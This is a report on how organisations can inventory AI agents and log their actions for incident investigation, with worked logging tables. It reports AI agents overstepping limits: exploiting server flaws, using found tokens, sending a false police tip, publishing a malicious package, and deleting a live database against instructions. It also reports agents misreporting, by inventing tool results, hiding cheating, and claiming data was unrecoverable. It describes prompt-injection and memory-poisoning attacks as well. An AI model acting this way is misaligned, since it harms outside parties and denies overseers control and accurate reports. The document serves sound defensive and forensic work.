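Suppose, with invented numbers, that an endpoint scan finds 120 agents and network monitoring finds 90, and that 60 agents are on both lists. The scan has found 60 of the 90 agents on the network list, or two thirds. If it has also found two thirds of all the agents in the company, then 120 is two thirds of the total:

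Estimated total = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The two lists together contain 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents, so about 30 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that the methods are independent, meaning that an agent on one list is as likely as any other agent to be on the second. Discovery methods often miss the same agents, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the company has another 60 agents on employees' own laptops at home, where neither method can detect them. The counts of 120, 90 and 60 and the estimate of 180 stay the same, but the true total is 240, and 90 agents are unseen instead of 30.

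Methods that look in different places cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If one scan covers laptops and the other covers cloud accounts, few agents can appear on both lists. With an overlap of 10, the formula gives 1,080 agents, even if the 200 on the lists are the only ones that exist. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. One list may contain process names and the other network addresses, and if the company fails to match 15 of the 60 shared agents, its estimate rises from 180 to 240.

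Shared blind spots are probably the bigger worry for an endpoint scan and a network monitor, so a company that has matched its lists carefully should treat 30 as a minimum. It could test this by choosing a few dozen employees at random and going through their tools with them, on both company and personal devices.

### How many organisations keep an inventory

The most quoted figure is that 21% of organisations keep a real-time registry of their agents. It comes from a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Another 32% of organisations had records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. About half therefore had some kind of list, most often in a custom or standalone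 database.

*The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report*, by the security vendor Akto, also found that 21% of organisations have a fully maintained inventory of agents and of their connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The match is encouraging, but in both surveys respondents rated their own inventories, perhaps too generously.

Token Security, which sells agent discovery, sponsored CSA's January 2026 survey of 418 professionals. Of the respondents, 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents, but 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. If everyone answered both questions, at least half were highly confident and had also discovered such an agent.

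CSA treats this as a contradiction and announced the result as 82% of enterprises having unknown agents. That slightly overstates the finding, because the respondents had already found these agents. An organisation that searches well will find more of them than one that never looks, and the survey cannot count agents that nobody has found.

Organisations seem to be less sure about their employees' use of AI, or more willing to admit that they do not know. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 respondents for the software company AvePoint, found that 17.6% of organisations did not know whether employees were using unapproved generative AI, up from 6.3% in 2025. The figures cover generative AI tools, not specifically agents.

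*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a Fortune 500 customer of the security firm CrowdStrike switched on agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents, though it had approved only 300. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the rest were in use without permission. The scan included coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, so it may have counted every installed copy, while one approval may cover a product that thousands of people use. CrowdStrike also reports an average of roughly 90 agents per employee. At that rate, a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, far too few for a Fortune 500 company, so the two figures are almost certainly counts of different things.

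The sponsors of these surveys all sell products for the problem they measured. The surveys are decent evidence that complete, current inventories are uncommon, but they don't reliably show how many agents a typical organisation has missed.

### Identifiers that outsiders can use

An inventory number usually means nothing outside the organisation that assigned it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not have used any entry in an OpenAI inventory until the two companies spoke. Researchers have therefore proposed identifiers that an agent would present to the services it uses. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that a unique identifier could link an action to an agent and its user, developer and deployer.

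*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in more detail and proposes an ID for each "instance", roughly one chat session or one run of an agent. Two instances of the same product can behave differently if they have different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one of them. User accounts and access tokens cannot distinguish between such instances.

The ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier combines a code for the system with a code for the instance, and the system code changes if the underlying model changes. The attributes could include the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

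Chan and colleagues use scam phone calls to show how these links could help. A user tells an agent to run a scam, and the agent creates subagents through several deployers to make the calls. The telephone company stores each subagent's ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers and follow the links from the subagents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace network addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. A careful scammer would also choose deployers that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone company refused to serve agents without one.

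An ID is also of little use if anyone can forge it. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to a service, invent one, or attach somebody else's to a malicious agent. Chan and colleagues suggest digital signatures and related techniques to guard against this, but warn that IDs should probably not be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation, because a misused ID could incriminate an innocent user. A valid signature also does not guarantee that the attached information is correct. For example, they note that as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document that describes the model.

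Developers have built or proposed several public registries. *AgentHub* (2025) describes the Agent Name Service, a directory modelled on the internet's Domain Name System, and the NANDA Index, which holds verifiable statements about what agents can do and are permitted to do. The MCP Registry lists servers that provide tools. These projects mainly help agents and services find each other, and *AgentHub* argues that they are not enough to serve as a full registry or to handle agents that create other agents.

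Standards are further behind. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking what information an agent's identity must include and whether it should be fixed or last for one task, in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of the comments, but NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". The project will at first cover agents inside an enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so its early results would not have helped Hugging Face much.

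An outside investigator may currently have no ID to look up. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that most do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI, let alone which instance they are.

### Whether an inventory can keep up

Teams change prompts, models and tools so often that an inventory kept in a spreadsheet and updated every quarter can be wrong within hours. The registries themselves also change. Entra Diff's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* reproduces a notice from Microsoft that organisations will have to register some agents again because Microsoft is replacing the registry's programming interface.

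Much of the updating can be automatic. The systems that deploy agents and issue their credentials can write a new version of an agent's entry each time they do so. In a CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, the company's software detected an engineer's Claude agent and registered it automatically. Such an entry will contain only what software can observe, such as the machine, the process and the account. A person still has to record why the engineer wanted the agent and whether anybody approved it, and accept ownership.

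Expiry dates help with agents that people have forgotten. An organisation can set an agent's credentials to lapse unless its owner confirms the inventory entry every 90 days. An abandoned agent then loses its access, and the inventory records its end date. Few organisations seem to be this strict. In CSA's January survey, only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

An out-of-date inventory entry is still useful if investigators can tell how old the information is, so each field should carry the date it was last confirmed. If a scan confirmed the support agent's tools on Monday and the export happened on Wednesday, investigators can check deployment records for changes in those two days instead of the agent's whole history. The model, prompt and tool versions change fastest, so the harness can log them at the start of every run. Investigators can then use the inventory mainly to find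 the agent's owner and logs.

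## What a useful record of an agent's action contains

A good inventory lets investigators find the right agent and its logs, but whether those logs explain the incident depends on what the harness recorded at each step. A deployer can decide what to record by starting from the possible causes that investigators will have to tell apart.

### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues trace agent incidents through system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They took this approach from safety-critical industries such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the error itself back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation's practices.

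System factors come from the agent's development and stay the same from one task to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the harness, and a fault in any of them can affect every user. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly. The next month, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

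Contextual factors are specific to the task. They are the user's request, the tools the agent had and the information it came across. For example, the request may be vague, a tool may fail, or a web page may contain hidden instructions.

Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. In the customer list leak, the support agent might have overlooked that the ticket came from outside the company. It might have misread a request for one customer's data as a request for everyone's, or sent the data when it should have asked the employee first. Or it might have had a legitimate reason to send the file but used the wrong address. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that agents have human-like mental states.

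All three groups could apply to the same leak. Someone may have hidden an instruction in a ticket (contextual), the harness may have failed to filter it out (system), and the model may have treated it as a command from the employee (cognitive). Each cause needs a different fix, often by a different company.

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep three kinds of information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. They match each item to the possible causes of an incident that investigators can test with it.

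| Kind | Information | Causes it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | User's prompts; material the agent read | Contextual |
| Activity logs | System prompt; records from parts of the harness | System |
| Activity logs | Reasoning traces; responses and actions; timestamps and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs, code | System |
| System documentation and access | Exact settings; access to the model or system | All three, mainly by re-running the incident |
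| Tool information | Version, permissions, state, errors | Contextual |

Few of these items help investigators identify cognitive errors. A deployer that keeps every ticket and system prompt but discards the agent's responses and reasoning has almost no evidence to test for such errors.

Some tool information never appears in the agent's log. For example, if a browser agent's log consists of screenshots, it may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep details of how the agent got access to a tool and of the tool's state before, during and after use.

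### What public accounts of EchoLeak leave out

EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a user's email and files. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions and get Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

Ezell and colleagues tried to apply their framework using only public information, but they soon ran out of information on each group of causes. Copilot's harness neither filtered out the malicious email nor stopped the confidential data from leaving, but the harness's design is not public. The email reached an inbox that Copilot could read, but little is known about which wordings of the email would have worked. As for cognitive errors, Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised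 them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

These last two possibilities would probably need different fixes. Clearer labels on text from outside the company might help a model that cannot tell a command from ordinary content, but would do little for one that can tell the difference and obeys anyway. To work out which possibility occurred, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and any reasoning trace. They would also need the change log for Microsoft's defences, to judge whether the fix removed the cause or only blocked similar emails.

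### The fields of one event

An agent's activity log consists largely of event records, one for each tool call. Each record should give the call's start and end times in UTC. Numbering the events within a run also helps, because it preserves their order even if the clocks on different machines are out of sync. METR lacked exact times for the actions of OpenAI's agents and had to estimate their order.

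The record also needs to identify the agent, the run, and the parent run if another run started this one. The agent identifier should match the agent's inventory entry and stay the same across runs, so investigators can find the owner. Each run should get its own identifier so they can tell Tuesday's run from Wednesday's.

A record needs separate fields for the requester and the credential because they can differ. In the invented case, the agent used the employee's database account, but a nightly schedule started the task, not a person. The requester field should allow for a schedule or another automatic trigger. The harness should fill in that field from the login or the scheduler, not from labels in the transcript, since OpenClaw can label one agent's instruction to another as a message from the "user". The credential field needs only a name or fingerprint.

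A useful record includes a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name, because a call to an export tool could fetch one customer's address or the whole database. When an agent operates a browser, the argument may be just a position on the screen. Pustozerova and colleagues call this the "semantic gap": a click on a certain region of a page is harder to interpret later than a click on the "approve" button. The harness can narrow the gap by storing the label of whatever the agent clicked.

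The result field should contain what the tool returned, including any error. The harness or the tool should write this field, because an agent that can write its own results can invent them, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

The record should show whether a person or a standing rule allowed the action and, if it was a person, who it was and what they saw. An approval field that contains only "yes" can mislead because it could mean either. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy a design allows from the autonomy the agent actually had at the time, which can range from a person reviewing the agent's code and pressing "approve" to the user authorising the agent in advance to act without asking.

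Finally, the record should include the versions of the model, system prompt and harness. The model name in a request may not identify the exact version that responds. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the request is for "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613".

### Five records of the leak

Suppose the company in the invented case had kept records like these. The support agent works through the day's tickets in a nightly job and starts a separate run for each ticket. A run can create subagents, which have their own run numbers.

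| Record | Time (UTC) | Run | Parent run | Credential | Tool and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 02:14:05 | 17 | None | Ticket reader | read_ticket: 4471 | Text of the ticket |
| B | 02:14:31 | 17 | None | None | start_subagent: "Get the customer data they need" | Accepted |
| C | 02:14:52 | 22 | 17 | Employee's database account | export_table: customers, all rows | 48,210 rows in customers.csv |
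| D | 02:15:20 | 22 | 17 | None | start_subagent: "Send the file to the link provided" | Accepted |
| E | 02:15:44 | 23 | 22 | None | upload_file: customers.csv, to an outside site | Upload complete |

All five records also contain the agent's identifier, the nightly schedule as requester, "no approval required", the model and configuration versions, and a correlation identifier, N-88. Every record of the nightly job has the same correlation identifier, so a search for N-88 finds them all, whichever machine they came from. An investigator can use the parent-run field to trace the upload in record E from run 23 to run 22, then to run 17 and ticket 4471.

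Suppose the records had no parent-run field and the job was handling six tickets at that moment, each in a run that had started a subagent with a similarly vague instruction. The investigator could still see that run 22 exported the list as part of job N-88, but couldn't tell from the five records which of the six tickets led to the export. The timing would suggest ticket 4471, but with six runs working in parallel, that would only be a guess.

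Without the result in record C, the company would not know how many customers to notify. Without the arguments in record E, it would not know which site to ask to delete the file.

The database log can also be linked to the other records if the harness sends the correlation identifier with each query and the database stores it. The single line that names the employee would then also contain N-88, and investigators could quickly confirm that the nightly job had sent the query while she slept.

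### What OpenTelemetry standardises

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for reporting what they do, so monitoring products from different companies can read the reports. Its basic unit, the span, records one timed operation. A span includes the identifier of the span that started it, and the spans of one task form a trace. Spans are linked in the same way as the runs and parent runs above.

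The project also defines the names and meanings of fields for generative AI, but these conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on August 21 they still had "Development" status and no official release.

The table below shows how the conventions treated the main fields as of April 2026. The last two rows come from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which lists the fields as they stood in November.

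| Field | Status |
|---|---|
| Type of operation; model provider | Required |
| Agent's identifier, name and version; conversation identifier; model requested | Required if available |
| Tool name; tool call identifier; name of the model that responded | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and result | Optional, off by default |
| System prompt; messages to and from the model | Optional, off by default |
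| Reasoning | A token count, with no separate field for the text |
| Requesting person; credential; approval | No field |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete records of inputs and outputs by default. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, since an engineer who wants to know why an agent is slow rarely needs to read customers' messages, but an investigator often does.

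With the default settings, record C would show that a tool called export_table ran at 02:14:52 without an error, but little else. It would omit the "all rows" argument and the 48,210 rows. In the April version, the span for a tool call didn't include the agent's name. The name was on the span for the agent's whole invocation, so an investigator would have to follow the link to that parent span to find it. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, is stricter and requires an agent name and a conversation identifier on every agent span.

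OpenTelemetry recommends a middle course for production systems that handle sensitive or bulky data. The software stores the content separately, under its own access controls, and puts a reference to it in the span. Engineers can then work with the spans, while only investigators open the content. But in April the project had not defined a common way to write these references, so each deployer had to choose its own.

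The lack of fields for the requester, credential and approval is more serious for investigators. TinyFish, an AI vendor, argues in its newsletter that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act, or within what limits. Deployers should add their own fields for now, although other companies' tools will not be able to interpret them.

The conventions also have no effect until someone writes code to produce the records. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) acknowledges that this takes substantial engineering time for each new agent framework, and describes a trial in which AI agents do much of the work and engineers review it. Developers have begun to help. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic launched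 a public beta that exports traces from its programming interface, managed agents and software development kits.

What gets recorded also depends on where the recording code runs. A gateway records the model requests that pass through it but, as Wang points out, misses tools that the agent runs locally. When an agent reaches a tool through MCP, the conventions describe how to pass the trace's identifier to the tool's server so that the agent's records and the server's can be linked. This works only if both sides support it.

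### Reasoning traces as evidence

Records A to E show what the support agent did, but not how it interpreted the ticket. A reasoning trace might contain an explicit plan or a false assumption, such as that the ticket came from a colleague. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI test in which an agent's chain of thought revealed its plan to cheat by skipping the tests meant to check its code. For EchoLeak, a trace could help show whether Copilot recognised the hidden commands as malicious.

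Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that the reasons a model writes down are not always the ones that produced its action. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that if developers penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, it can learn to hide the behaviour. An investigator who relies on a reasoning trace therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, and only the system documentation is likely to contain that.

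More recently, AISI replayed its July incident and found that Mythos 5's stated reason for attacking, that its targets were simulated, poorly predicted when it would attack.

Traces are still useful despite these findings, because some of what they contain can be checked against other records. If the support agent wrote that the ticket requested the full customer list, an investigator can read the ticket, but there may be no record to check if the agent wrote that the employee would approve. A written plan to do something harmful, followed by the matching tool calls, is strong evidence that the action wasn't a mistake. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that it was a mistake, because the model may have left the plan out of the trace.

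Deployers often can't get the full reasoning trace because the providers of models such as Claude and Gemini return only summaries. A summary may omit a plan the model considered and dropped, or the point where it began to follow a hidden instruction. It can also understate what it includes, much as one of METR's AI analysts failed to make an agent's deception clear.

Pustozerova and colleagues want incident records to include every token of reasoning. A deployer that receives only summaries of the reasoning cannot meet that standard by itself, but it can save the identifier that comes with each response, a field that OpenTelemetry recommends. The developer may be able to use that identifier to find the full trace, if it still has the trace.

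### Additional fields for attacks

Pustozerova and colleagues published a framework in September 2026 specifically for attacks on agents. They describe the work of Ezell and colleagues as focused on non-security incidents, but that description is too narrow, because the work also covers EchoLeak, which was a prompt injection attack. The two lists of evidence overlap heavily, but the newer one adds several items, of which memory is probably the most important.

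Suppose the support agent keeps notes between runs, and three weeks before the leak, someone used a different ticket to trick it into saving an instruction to answer any request for data with the full customer list. Ticket 4471 could then be an innocent request from a customer who wanted a copy of their own details. Investigators who followed records A to E would find that ticket and might accuse the wrong person. To find the earlier ticket, they would need a record of every note the agent read and wrote, including each note's version and the run that wrote it.

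Pustozerova and colleagues consider the agent's input more important than its execution log. An attacker's text may be in the agent's context only briefly, so they want deployers to store the full context in a form that nobody can alter. They also want deployers to record the full chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task, and the trust boundaries, meaning which sources the agent was supposed to obey and which it should have treated only as information.

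The record should show investigators both how the system was designed and what actually happened. It should list the tools the agent could use and those it did use, as well as the planned set of agents and the set that ran. It should also include messages between agents, because each component can work as intended while their interaction causes harm.

The list includes the authentication tokens that the agent used, which help to trace its actions. As in the inventory, the log should hold only a fingerprint of each token.

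The two groups also differ on what a company should include in reports it shares externally. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs, while Pustozerova and colleagues prefer broad categories to narrative text, to protect privacy. Categories are safer to share, but an outside reader who sees only "prompt injection, customer data" could not check the company's explanation.

The newer list has 17 items and is based on expert judgement rather than a trial with real incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues don't settle which items should be mandatory, or how much activity before and after an incident the log should cover. A deployer that can't keep everything could record the identifiers for every action, since they take up little space, and keep the full content only for the actions that could do the most damage.

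## Which commands need the fullest record

Most of what an agent does is routine. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company, which sells logging software, logged what coding agents did on its developers' machines. The agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). An investigator doesn't need a permanent copy of every file an agent read, but will want every detail of a command that wiped a customer table.

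A sensitive command is an action whose misuse could cause serious or irreversible harm, so it needs a fuller record. It can be a shell command, a payment or a click on a web page.

### A test for sensitivity

A deployer can ask five questions about an action:

- Is it hard to undo?
- Does it affect people or systems outside the organisation?
- Does it give anyone, including an agent, more access than before?
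- Does it expose data or spend money?
- Does it change the logs or the monitoring?

If any answer is yes, the harness should keep a full record, with the complete arguments and result, the approval, and whatever the agent had read shortly before. Otherwise metadata is enough: the time, agent, run, tool, target and outcome.

Alerts need a stricter rule because they interrupt somebody. A sensible rule is to send an alert for any change to the logs or monitoring. An alert should also go out for any action that is hard to undo and affects outsiders, money or live business data, unless a person approved that particular action.

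The same command can delete a temporary file or a year of invoices, so the harness has to check the arguments as well as the name of the tool. Some products already sort actions in a similar way to decide when to ask permission. Anthropic's browser agent asks the user before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information into a page, and the product blocks some actions altogether. A deployer could start from those categories of action when deciding what to log.

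### The police tip and Anthropic's October report

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about open cases. Claude submitted the site's form, saying that it might have information about a murder.

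Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police looked for the tip only after Anthropic told them about it. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to October 7, 81 days after the tip was submitted.

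Two days later Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts such behaviour into four categories. The examples and models below come from Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026).

| What Claude did | Example | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server | Extracted code from a university's server, then used a flaw to run a calculation there | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 |
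| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Sent the false police tip | Haiku 4.5 and an unreleased research model |
| Reached data behind a token or a fee | Found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and queried the server directly | Mythos 5 |
| Used URL shorteners to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages | Shortened an address that was too long for the tool | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and others |

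These examples began as web searches, scientific data analysis or form-filling, not as hacking exercises. In the university case, the public tool that Claude needed had returned an error. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July. As far as it knows, no case involved customer data or its own internal systems. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

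Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, which it began to do in July. It started with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access, moved on to tests that deliberately allowed it, and then widened the search to less serious behaviour. This order was reasonable, but it placed a false police tip near the end of the review. The volume of transcripts probably added to the delay, because Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times. Fortune's account does not give the date Anthropic found the tip, so it is unclear how many of the 81 days passed before Anthropic found it and how many passed between finding and reporting it. The operator of da.gd, a URL shortener, also reported the behaviour in the URL-shortener category to Anthropic.

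In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the company conceded alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic is also relying on classifiers, models that check an agent's behaviour.

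#### Why a list of dangerous commands would miss it

Security teams often search for risky shell commands. Elastic, for example, searches for commands that download a program and immediately run it. Such searches would not find the police tip, because the agent only typed into a web page and pressed a button.

Anthropic had a more general defence by the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Submitting a form on a website the agent has permission to visit is neither an escape nor unexpected access, so this classifier might well have let the tip through too.

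The five questions work better because they concern effects. A tip to the police affects people outside the organisation, and the sender may not be able to withdraw it. A harness can apply the questions automatically by watching for POST requests, which browsers usually send when someone submits a form. Fully recording every POST request to an outside site would probably have captured the tip. It would also capture logins and some searches, so the harness would need to examine the page and the text before alerting anyone.

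This rule misses data that an agent sends by putting it in a web address and fetching the page, which needs no POST request. A shortened address also hides its destination, so the record should include the final address after any redirects.

### What to record for each kind of action

The table lists what a full record should add to the ordinary event fields for nine kinds of action.

| Action | Details to add |
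|---|---|
| Deleting or overwriting data | Exact target; number of rows or files; whether it was live or test data; the latest backup |
| Reading or creating credentials | Name or fingerprint; where the agent found it; what it gives access to |
| Changing permissions | The account affected; its permissions before and after |
| Installing or publishing code | Package name, exact version and fingerprint; where it came from or went |
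| Sending data out | Final destination; size; a copy or fingerprint of the data |
| Paying | Amount, payee and payment reference; the person or rule that approved it |
| Submitting a form | Page address; text in each field; label of the button; the site's reply |
| Starting another agent | The instruction; the tools and credentials passed on; the new run's identifier |
| Changing logging or monitoring | Old and new settings, recorded by a system that the agent can't change |

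Commands that publish code need this much detail because the code can spread quickly. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that a Claude model published a malicious Python package during a cybersecurity test and that 15 real systems downloaded it. As with LiteLLM, the owners of such systems need the exact version and dates to tell whether they are affected. The package was one of three incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30. Anthropic dates the earliest to April, but it began reviewing the transcripts only on July 23.

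#### Refused and failed attempts

The harness should record a failed command as fully as if it had succeeded. If an agent tries to delete the customer table and the database rejects the command, no data is lost, but the owner needs to know that the agent tried.

Anthropic's cases give another reason to log refused actions as well as successful ones. An agent that works around a restriction has usually been refused first. If the log has only successful actions, a request to a map server looks like ordinary research. An earlier refusal would show that the agent was looking for another way to get access.

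A harness that records a call only after the tool returns will miss any call that a classifier blocked. It should therefore write one entry before the call and another afterwards with the outcome. The second entry should show whether a person refused the call, a rule blocked it, the agent lacked permission or an ordinary error occurred. All four could otherwise appear as "failed", though only an ordinary error is likely to be a technical problem.

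#### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission. Lemkin published parts of the conversation, in which the agent admitted running a database command without approval and wrote that it had "panicked". It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and the restoration worked.

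The conversation was good evidence of what Lemkin had asked for, and so of whether the agent had authority to act, but poor evidence of the damage. The agent wrote its explanation after the event and was wrong about the one part Lemkin could easily test. Its claim that it "panicked" is no more reliable as an account of the cause. Lemkin would have learned sooner that he could recover the data from the database's own record of the command, the number of rows it removed and the latest backup.

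According to Clauday's *Anthropic's OpenClaw Filter Burns Real Quota*, this kind of accident happened again on April 23, when the coding tool Cursor deleted a production database while running Claude Opus 4.6.

### Where to capture the record

No single point in a computer system has access to all the details in these tables. An action passes through the harness, the operating system, the network and often a cloud provider, and each can record a different part of it.

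#### Harness hooks

A hook is a point at which the harness runs another program, for instance before each shell command. Cursor sends the program a description of what the agent is about to do, and can wait for it to return "allow", "deny" or "ask". If the program returns "ask", Cursor asks the user to confirm.

Elastic's hook is a script of about 280 lines that records shell commands, file reads and edits, calls to MCP servers, new subagents and failed tool calls. It always returns "allow", because Elastic wanted to observe its developers' agents without slowing them down. In the two months after the rollout in May, the hook recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines.

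Each hook entry records the user, machine, session, model and command, so hooks are the best way to identify which agent and run took an action. Elastic's script does not collect prompts, responses or reasoning. It also misses developers who log in to Cursor with a personal account.

If the hook script crashes, Cursor by default still runs the action, and the log is missing an entry. Elastic chose this behavior deliberately, and it is a sensible default for reading files. For deleting live data, a deployer may prefer Cursor's stricter setting, which blocks the action if the script fails. A bug in the script could then stop someone's work, but only when the agent tried something sensitive.

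The hook's log can also be tampered with. On a Mac, the user's account can edit the file before it reaches the central store, and a coding agent normally runs under that account. Elastic therefore treats it as a warning sign when an active machine suddenly stops sending these logs.

Many coding agents also save transcripts. Claude Code's transcripts record every action on the user's own machine, and *Lab Notes* (2026) describes them as valuable to investigators but generally unprotected. Investigators also have to know where to look, because the folders listed in IRFlow's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts* differ by product.

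#### Operating-system process records

A hook may record one shell command where the operating system records dozens of processes. If an agent runs a script called release.sh, the hook records the script's name. The operating system can record each program that the script starts, with its arguments and the program that started it.

Security software on laptops and servers already records commands, but the records rarely show whether the developer or the agent issued a command, because the agent runs under the developer's account. A record may show that Cursor started a process, but developers can also type commands into Cursor themselves.

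Elastic describes a case in which a coding agent started a reverse tunnel, which makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. The agent also set up a LaunchAgent, a Mac feature that starts a program automatically. Together these can expose an administration page to anyone online, so Elastic advises treating the combination as severe. However, the same records would fit a developer who had asked for help managing a machine remotely. The developer's prompt could have shown whether this was the case, but process records do not contain prompts.

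#### Network gateways

A network gateway can log where traffic goes, when, and how much. Most traffic is encrypted, so the gateway can read the contents only if the organisation has set it up to decrypt them. Even without the contents, the log can show that a large file went to an unfamiliar site.

A gateway between the agent and its model receives much more. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises an August diary from SANS, which sells security training, about a decoy server that imitated a model provider. Someone included the decoy in an offering of "free" models, and a real coding agent connected to it. The agent sent its session history, the output of file operations, its working folders and a list of its tools. The operator of any model service can see this kind of material, and a deployer's own gateway could record it for investigators.

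#### Cloud control-plane logs

A cloud provider's control plane creates, changes and deletes resources such as servers and databases. Its log records each request, the credential used and whether the request succeeded. Amazon's logging service, CloudTrail, records these requests by default but records access to individual stored files only if the customer turns that on.

The control-plane log does not cover everything that happens inside a resource. It shows an agent's request to delete a whole database server, but a command to delete one table is an ordinary query that only the database's own log can show.

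#### One command at four capture points

Suppose an agent runs release.sh, and the script contains an old line that deletes the live orders database.

| Capture point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness hook | The agent, the run and the command "./release.sh" | Everything the script did |
| Process records | 34 processes, including a cloud tool with the instruction to delete "orders-prod" | Who asked for the release; whether the deletion succeeded |
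| Network gateway | A short encrypted connection to the cloud provider | The request itself |
| Control-plane log | A successful request to delete "orders-prod", and the credential | Whether a person or an agent made the request |

An investigator with only the hook's log would see a routine release. With only the control-plane log, they would see a deletion under a developer's credential and might blame the developer. The process records link the two events because they contain both the script and the deletion.

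A harness that classified this command by its name alone would have kept only metadata. The control plane is the better place to trigger the alert because it detects the deletion however the agent requested it.

### Ten actions from one session

In another invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a company's sign-up page. The agent takes these ten actions in order.

| Action | Record | Reason |
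|---|---|---|
| Lists the project's files | Metadata only | Harmless and repeatable |
| Reads the sign-up code | Metadata only | The version-control system has a copy |
| Reads a settings file that contains a database password | Full | Gives the agent access it did not have |
| Installs a package that checks email addresses | Full | Brings in outside code, as LiteLLM's users did |
| Edits the sign-up code | Metadata only | Version control keeps both versions |
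| Tries to open the company's password store, which refuses | Full | Success would have given it more access |
| Starts a subagent to ask the email supplier about errors | Full | Passes on instructions and access |
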